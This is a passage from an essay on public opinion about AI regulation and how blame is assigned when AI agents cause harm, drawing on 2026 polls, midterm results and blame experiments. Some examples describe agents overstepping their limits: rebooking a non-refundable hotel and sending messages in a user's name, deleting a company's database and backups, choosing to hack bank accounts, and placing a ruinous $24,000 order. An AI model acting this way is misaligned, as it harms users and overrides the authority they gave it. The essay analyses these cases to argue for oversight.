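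Some polls have asked about regulation while mentioning a downside. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development, and 86% supported the standards anyway. On the pace of development, 47% wanted American AI companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But slower development is a small sacrifice for anyone who doesn't expect much from AI. A poll that paired the same standards with a higher subscription fee would be a harder test of support.

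Forced choices give people less opportunity to agree with everything. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June poll of American voters that paired policies against each other:

| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
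| Required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its wording probably raised support for mandatory standards. That option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the option of no regulation placed all responsibility on users. The last two rows are more informative because they are about how to run a system of oversight, and a clear majority chose the stricter version each time.

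*UK Compass*, a 2026 survey, asked British respondents about six trade-offs between safety and economic opportunity. On four, respondents chose regulation by margins of between three to one and seven to one, but they were almost evenly divided on digital identity and on access to health service data. They seem to have considered what each policy involved rather than automatically choosing the stricter option.

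So the preference for oversight is fairly solid, but how much it matters to people is much less certain. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and 37% thought it very urgent. But people can call any number of issues urgent without having to choose between them, as they must when they vote for a candidate.

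### What the November elections showed about salience

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The side opposing development won 40 of them (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped the builders.

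AI seems to have had little effect on people's choice of candidate. Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polls for Republicans, said AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. Exit polls seem to contradict him. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. CBS and NBC have shared exit polls in past elections, so both figures may come from the same interviews.

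The difference between the two results could easily come from the questions asked. Cygnal's figure appears to count people who put AI ahead of every other issue, while voters in an exit poll can call several issues major. A voter who disliked a planned data centre but cared most about prices would count toward the 56% but not the 1%. Salience is an issue's importance relative to other issues, so Cygnal's figure comes closer to measuring it.

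It is hard to tell from individual candidates' results whether voters punished support for AI. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) appeared, 13 had records that strongly favoured AI. But Republicans were losing all over the country, and the figure means little unless we know what share of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

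The campaign group Public First is a better comparison because it spent money on candidates from both parties who favoured AI safety rules. Gage reports that the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost. Party evidently mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. CBS News likewise found that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates.

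Much of the anger was about things people could see locally. Voters complained about electricity bills, water use and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said the voters he heard from were upset by a sense that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, rather than by any single use of AI.

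In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% in spring to 61% in summer, within about four months. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance. More than 90% of the summer respondents had also taken part in the spring, so the rise in opposition was not caused by interviewing different people.

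The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects also rose, from 41% to 53% in a year (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

An agent on a phone produces no traffic, noise or planning notice, so voters may pay little attention to agents even after most people know what they do. The elections did not test this, because none of the measures gave voters a say about agents. A county can refuse permission for a building but has little power over the software on its residents' phones. Some people who were uneasy about AI may have voted against a data centre because it was the only part of AI on the ballot.

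AI could also matter more to the people politicians listen to most than Cygnal's 1% suggests. In *UK Compass*, supporters of regulation were more likely to be politically active and to vote. This may only mean that politically active people have stronger opinions about everything, but a party that ignored supporters of regulation could still lose their backing.

### The kind of oversight people ask for

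Suppose the traveller's agent cancels a hotel, books a more expensive, non-refundable one, and sends the first hotel an apology in the traveller's name. The model behind it might have passed every safety test before release, since none of this is dangerous. Other rules would have helped more. A limit on the agent's permissions could have stopped it from spending over $300 or making a non-refundable booking without the traveller's agreement. A record of its activity would show which options it considered and what it sent to whom. If agents had to identify themselves, the first hotel would have known that software wrote the message and could have asked for confirmation before releasing the room.

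People who picture AI as something that answers questions are unlikely to think of these rules. They might instead ask for accurate answers, labels on AI-generated images or protection for children, all of which suit a chat assistant. The table lists what someone would need to know to think of each kind of oversight on their own.

| Kind of oversight | What a person would need to know |
|---|---|
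| Safety tests before release | AI could be dangerous |
| A human to appeal to | A decision went against them, and a computer may have made it |
| Limits on permissions | AI can spend money or send messages without asking |
| Records of activity | AI takes steps that its owner does not see |
| Identification of agents | A message or booking may come from software |

If this is right, a lag would weaken demand for safety tests only a little, and demand for the last three much more. The most popular policies in the polls are consistent with the argument, because they are checks on a model before people start using it. In Verasight's July poll of 1,690 adults, 89% wanted AI companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% wanted independent review before release, and 80% wanted the government to have the power to block a risky system.

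But pollsters chose these policies, so their popularity doesn't show what people would have suggested themselves. A policy can also be missing from a poll because the pollster didn't think of it. Perhaps most people would support activity records as strongly as safety tests if pollsters asked about them.

Some survey evidence suggests that few people oppose specific limits on agents. In the British survey, 65% wanted a way to appeal to a human and 61% wanted information about how AI had reached a decision, according to NatCen. An activity record would provide much of that information. About three-quarters of respondents in the Rutgers survey wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, which is close to wanting agents to identify themselves. In YouGov's April poll on shopping agents, 80% would either forbid purchases or insist on approving each one.

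The argument is therefore about what people ask for without prompting, which a pollster's list does not measure. A person can support a spending limit when a pollster describes it, yet never write to a politician about one, look for one when choosing an agent, or notice that a company has removed it. Similarly, most Facebook users in the 2013 study could not have complained about hidden posts, because they did not know that the software hid any.

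A vignette experiment could test whether demand for oversight depends on understanding agents. Researchers would give a third of the participants a short description of a chat assistant that helps with travel plans, another third a description of an agent that books and pays for travel, and the rest nothing to read. All participants would then describe in their own words the rules AI companies should have to follow. Coders who did not know which group each person was in would count mentions of permissions, records and identification.

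If people in all three groups proposed similar rules, understanding agents would make little difference to the oversight people want. If readers of the second description mentioned permissions and records far more often than everyone else, a lag in understanding would be reducing demand for those kinds of oversight. The group that read nothing would show which rules the public already proposes without a description. A final question listing the rules would separate people who had not thought of a spending limit from people who didn't want one.

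### Whether legislators need the public to ask

Legislators might require activity records even if the public never thinks of them. Passengers did not have to understand flight recorders before regulators required them on airliners. Voters can want safe planes and leave the details to aviation experts, and AI policy could work the same way.

The November elections give this objection some support. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI does not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But he concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, because Democrats had won large majorities and treated AI as a priority. He expected Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that would set tough safety standards and require the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though President Trump would still have to sign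 it. If that happens, Congress will have acted without much detailed demand from voters.

Broad public support does not always lead to legislation, however. In Britain, the governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. Parker (2025) wrote in *Great (public) expectations* that by December 2025 the government was opting for a lighter approach than once planned, even though research by her own organisation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, and others showed that the public wanted stricter controls. A preference held by nearly nine in ten people had not been enough to keep the government to its original plan. One plausible reason is that AI is a low priority for voters, so the government expects to lose few votes by waiting.

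The bill Hashim expected would mostly govern models. Rules on testing and approval would not by themselves determine how much a personal agent may spend without asking permission. Hashim also mentioned possible strict liability for developers, which could push companies to limit what their agents do even if Congress didn't specify the limits.

Companies have more reason than most voters to help settle such questions. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told the webinar that Mills reported on that some industry leaders seem to invite regulation while hoping for very little of it. Penniman advocates strict rules, so he is not a neutral judge of their motives. But whatever their motives, companies that sell agents will certainly read the details of a law on agents.

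A rule that an agent must remain "under human control" could require its owner to approve every payment, or only require that the owner can switch it off. Eight in ten Americans want human control, and most of them might accept either version if they had never pictured an agent spending money. Anthropic has already removed most approval requests from Claude Code by default. If a law allowed the same change in personal agents, people who still thought of them as chat assistants would have little reason to object.

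## Whom people blame when an agent causes harm

In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted a company's entire database and all its backups. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) cites the case in a discussion of who should answer for harm AI causes. The Guardian called the agent's account of events a "confession" in its headline, and readers who took that literally may have blamed the agent. Others may have blamed whoever gave the agent access to the data, the firm that built the agent, or Anthropic.

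About nine in ten Americans want guardrails for AI. These could be limits that companies must build into their agents or a duty on users to check what their agents do. People make demands of whoever they blame, so if a lag in understanding changes whom they blame, it could also change which kind of guardrail they ask for.

### When the system chooses the means

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with about 690 British and American adults, recruited through Prolific. In most of the stories, an AI system used by millions of people hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. The parties' scores did not have to add up to 100.

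The second experiment varied the AI's autonomy. In the first version, a user called Henry Brown told the AI to get money by breaking into the accounts. In the second, he asked it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose to hack. In the third, he talked about his political plans, and the AI decided by itself to acquire money and influence. The fourth experiment used the first two versions and added a developer. The table shows how much participants thought each party had caused the losses.

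| Version of the story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sets goal and means | 82 | 62 | – |
| User sets goal, AI sets means | 51 | 80 | – |
| AI sets goal and means | 48 | 78 | – |
| User sets goal and means; developer ignored test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| User sets goal, AI sets means; developer tested too little | 38 | 73 | 82 |

Blame followed the same pattern. In the second experiment, blame for the user fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the means, and blame for the AI rose from 47 to 74. Letting the AI also choose the goal made no significant difference. People's judgements therefore seem to depend mainly on whether they know that the AI chose its own steps, and someone who pictures a chat assistant is likely to miss that.

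However, the user in the first version asked for a crime and the story called him malicious, while in the second version he asked for something innocent. This difference must explain some of the fall in his blame, but the experiment can't show how much. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, an older study, avoids this problem. It found that people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit for a result even when its autonomous behaviour had not contributed directly to the task.

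People still hold an AI less responsible than a person for the same choice. In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI when it made that decision.

Adding the developer reduced the user's blame from 50 to 36 in the version where the AI chose the means, but left the AI's blame much the same. The drop in the user's blame is surprising because the new story also made the user, Brown, look more careless. He went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it constantly. The developer received 82 points of blame, but the story said the developer's safety tests had fallen short of technical standards. A company that had tested its product properly might have received much less.

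In the fifth experiment, participants read that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the work, and a tool, which carried it out. When the AI chose the means, blame for the user was only 28, although his request was the same as before. Learning more about how an agent works may therefore shift blame away from its user. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison is between separate experiments with different participants and other small differences in the wording of the stories.

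### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person working most closely with it can take the blame, even if they had little control over it, while the technology's reputation survives. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the coverage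 concentrated on them and neglected the people who had designed and managed the plant.

A self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 after failing to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). A company that keeps a "human in the loop" can blame that person when something goes wrong, an idea the paper also applies to newer AI. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds that the nearest human is often the easiest party to sue, and that observers notice that person's failure to step in more easily than any other part of an accident.

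An agent's owner could easily be blamed for harm they had little real control over. Suppose the agent asked permission before a disastrous action and the owner clicked "yes". The record would make the owner look in control, but that approval may not show real control, since the testers Anthropic hired approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A driver who trusts driver assistance too much has the same problem after a crash, because the manual said to keep watching the road.

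### When the machine takes the blame

The opposite worry is that people who see an AI as an agent will blame it instead of the company. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes how a responsible party can escape public anger by scapegoating the computer.

Stanford's hospital made this kind of excuse in 2020. Only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident doctors received doses in the first round of Covid vaccinations, while some administrators and people working from home were on the list. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. Protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also held signs saying they didn't trust "them", so the excuse worked only partly.

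In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether describing an AI as having a mind shifts blame in this way. In one experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed a violent video to a three-year-old. For half of them, the AI was called Tony, could "make intentional decisions" and liked playing the guitar. Participants then divided responsibility among five parties. Tony received 10.2%, compared with 5.8% for the nameless AI, and the company received 23.2% when the AI was Tony, compared with 29.5% when it was nameless.

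These results only just reached significance, and only because Joo used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The programmer and the people who ran the AI kept roughly the same shares. In another experiment, 163 people rated each party separately, so blaming the AI more did not force them to blame anyone else less. A human-like description again increased blame for the AI, but blame for the company did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly. The company may therefore have received less blame in the earlier experiment partly because people had to divide a fixed total. The data are from early 2022, before ChatGPT. The descriptions also made the AI seem more able to feel as well as to plan.

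### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

Courts often have to divide a fixed total of responsibility, but they can't assign any of it to an AI system, which is not a legal person and has no money to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined to whom people reassign the AI's share when they learn this.

Researchers recruited 199 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree and trained them to recognise legal fault. Each acted as a juror in two of four cases, all involving a loss of $100,000. In one case, a restaurant owner asked an agent to fix his slow website. The agent found that the server was full and deleted old data without asking. Most of that data belonged to a neighbour's shop. The neighbour had set up the shared server and ignored two emails advising him to make backups.

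In the first phase, the jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that developed and deployed it. In the second, they learned that the AI could not bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned some of the rules for converting fault into compensation, and a calculator showed what each party would pay.

Only 36% of jurors gave the AI any fault in either of their cases. In the deletion case, 37% of verdicts gave it some fault. Two jurors in that case knew that the agent had acted alone but disagreed about the company's responsibility. One gave the agent 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. The other gave it 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

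However, the agent that acted autonomously was not unusual in being blamed. In another case, 40% of verdicts assigned some fault to an AI system that repeated passages from an unpublished novel a user had uploaded. The stories differed in many other ways, so the comparison is rough.

Three jurors happened to start with identical shares in the case of the novel, and then moved the AI's 15% in different ways.

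| Verdict | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror who ended with 55% for the company gave it the AI's entire share. The one who chose 47% scaled up everyone's share in proportion:

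new share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's share)

For the user, this is 100 × 35 ÷ 85, or about 41%. The juror who chose 30% reduced the company's share and gave more to the victim and the user.

Nguyen and colleagues found that in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its fault moved to the user, the victim or both. That figure is measured against a standard in which the company takes on all the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee's. Another standard is to divide the AI's fault among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. By that standard, the company received less blame than expected, and the user or victim more, in only 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors favoured the company, because a juror who keeps the other parties' relative shares the same has not changed their mind about any of them.

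Knowing the financial consequences rarely changed a verdict enough to trigger a different legal rule. This happened in 10 of 258 verdicts by jurors who had learned about a rule with a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 by those who had not. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that a company found negligent should also be liable for the user's share if the user can't pay. This would not help in the 23 verdicts where the AI's fault moved only to the victim.

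The jurors' ratings of agency and experience in everyday AI systems, from 0 to 100, hardly predicted how much fault they had given the AI. The correlation was 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither differed significantly from zero. The data rule out a moderate or strong relationship, but not a weak one.

This counts against the simple view that people who see more agency in AI blame it more. But the jurors were rating products like ChatGPT, and someone could see little agency in ChatGPT while recognising that the agent in the story acted alone. Answers to the two agency questions were also only moderately consistent with each other, which would make any real relationship look weaker. Joo asked participants about the particular AI in each story and found a clearer link, with a correlation of 0.36 between the AI's perceived agency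 and its share of the responsibility.

### Which worry has more support

The experiments give some support to both worries, but most people did not respond in either way. When Carro and Lagnado's participants knew that the AI had chosen the means and the developer had neglected its tests, they blamed the user least and the developer most. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, and the product's autonomy did not protect the company from blame.

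The crumple zone idea is more plausible when people think the human was in charge. The user received most of the blame when he had set both the goal and the means, so people who wrongly believe that an agent's owner set both will probably blame the owner too. A human who shares control with a machine may also get more than their share of the blame. Awad and colleagues (2020), whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that people blamed an automated car less than its human driver when both had made mistakes. But in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants gave machine drivers substantial blame, often as much as they gave human drivers in similar roles.

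The evidence that companies benefit when people see AI as an agent is weaker, because it depends heavily on how researchers measure blame. In court, both worries can come true at once. If a jury blames the AI and then moves the AI's share of the blame to the user, the user is held responsible for what the AI did, and the company pays less than if it had absorbed that share.

These findings come from hypothetical cases, which leave out much of what produces a crumple zone. Elish's operators were blamed while the facts were still unclear and reporters relied on statements from officials and the plant's managers. Participants in an experiment get the facts in a few sentences, including who chose the means. Nobody tries to mislead them, and they lose nothing if they are wrong. A real jury hears lawyers argue for days and has to reach a verdict together. Hacking a bank is also unusual for a personal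 agent, and people may judge an overpriced hotel booking differently.

These experiments told people how much the system had done by itself, which is their most serious gap for the question of a lag. None withheld this information and compared the verdicts of people who pictured a chat assistant with those of people who pictured an agent. The purchase example below shows how their verdicts might differ.

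### A ruinous purchase, judged twice

A caterer asks her agent to find a good deal on folding chairs for a wedding. She has connected her business's payment card and allowed the agent to buy things without asking her. The agent finds that chairs are much cheaper in bulk and places a nonrefundable order for 2,000 of them, spending $24,000 she needed for rent and wages. The company that makes the agent had not given it a spending limit.

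One of her neighbours thinks of AI as a tool that does what people type. He assumes she ordered 2,000 chairs by mistake, or clicked "confirm" without reading. He puts 80% of the fault on her and 20% on the company, for not making the screen clearer. He would tell other owners to be more careful and might support a warning label.

Another neighbour knows that agents choose their own steps. She assigns 20% of the blame to the caterer for not setting a limit, 40% to the company for selling an agent without one, and 40% to the agent for buying far more chairs than a wedding needs. A court then tells her that the agent can't bear fault, so she has to reassign its share. The shares are invented, and the table assumes that the caterer's compensation falls in proportion to her own fault, as it does in many American states.

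| Verdict | Caterer's fault | Company's fault | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures a tool | 80% | 20% | $4,800 |
| Pictures an agent, gives its share to the company | 20% | 80% | $19,200 |
| Pictures an agent, divides its share in proportion | 33% | 67% | $16,000 |
| Pictures an agent, gives its share to the caterer | 60% | 40% | $9,600 |

The neighbour who pictures an agent always makes the company pay more, but the amount can double depending on who she gives the agent's share of the blame to. She will probably demand a spending limit if she asks why the agent was able to spend so much. If she concludes only that the agent went rogue, she may want it switched off without asking anything of the company.

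The other neighbour's picture doesn't have to lead him to blame the caterer, because people who think a tool is faulty often blame the manufacturer. In a survey by Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to retailers, 51% said the AI platform should be responsible for an unauthorised or mistaken purchase, 23% said the retailer and only 19% accepted responsibility themselves, according to Chain Store Age. Those respondents were imagining their own money being spent, and observers can be harsher on users. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged other people's bad experiences with AI, and many faulted the user for failing to understand its limits or to walk away, while others blamed the programmer.

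The neighbours would disagree less if they could see what the caterer had asked for. But *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. If the neighbours see only a $24,000 payment, each has to guess what she asked for from their own mental model of AI. A lag in public understanding could harm the caterer most here, because neighbours who think of AI as a tool would infer an instruction that she never gave.

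Even with a complete record, people could still disagree about who is to blame. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, distinguishes permission to spend from permission to judge. The caterer had let the agent pay for chairs, but she hadn't clearly let it decide how many she needed. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), courts have not settled whether such a purchase counts as the product's behaviour or the user's decision. For now, public intuition may influence the outcome more than in an ordinary dispute over a faulty appliance.

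Better understanding would not always help the caterer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), discussing British negligence law, suggests that users may become more liable for harm to others as the dangers of agents become commonly known. Similar reasoning could apply to people who lose their own money. In 2026 the caterer can say she had no idea an agent might buy 2,000 chairs. Once most people know that agents make such decisions, a neighbour who understands agents well may assign her more than 20% of the blame for not setting a limit.
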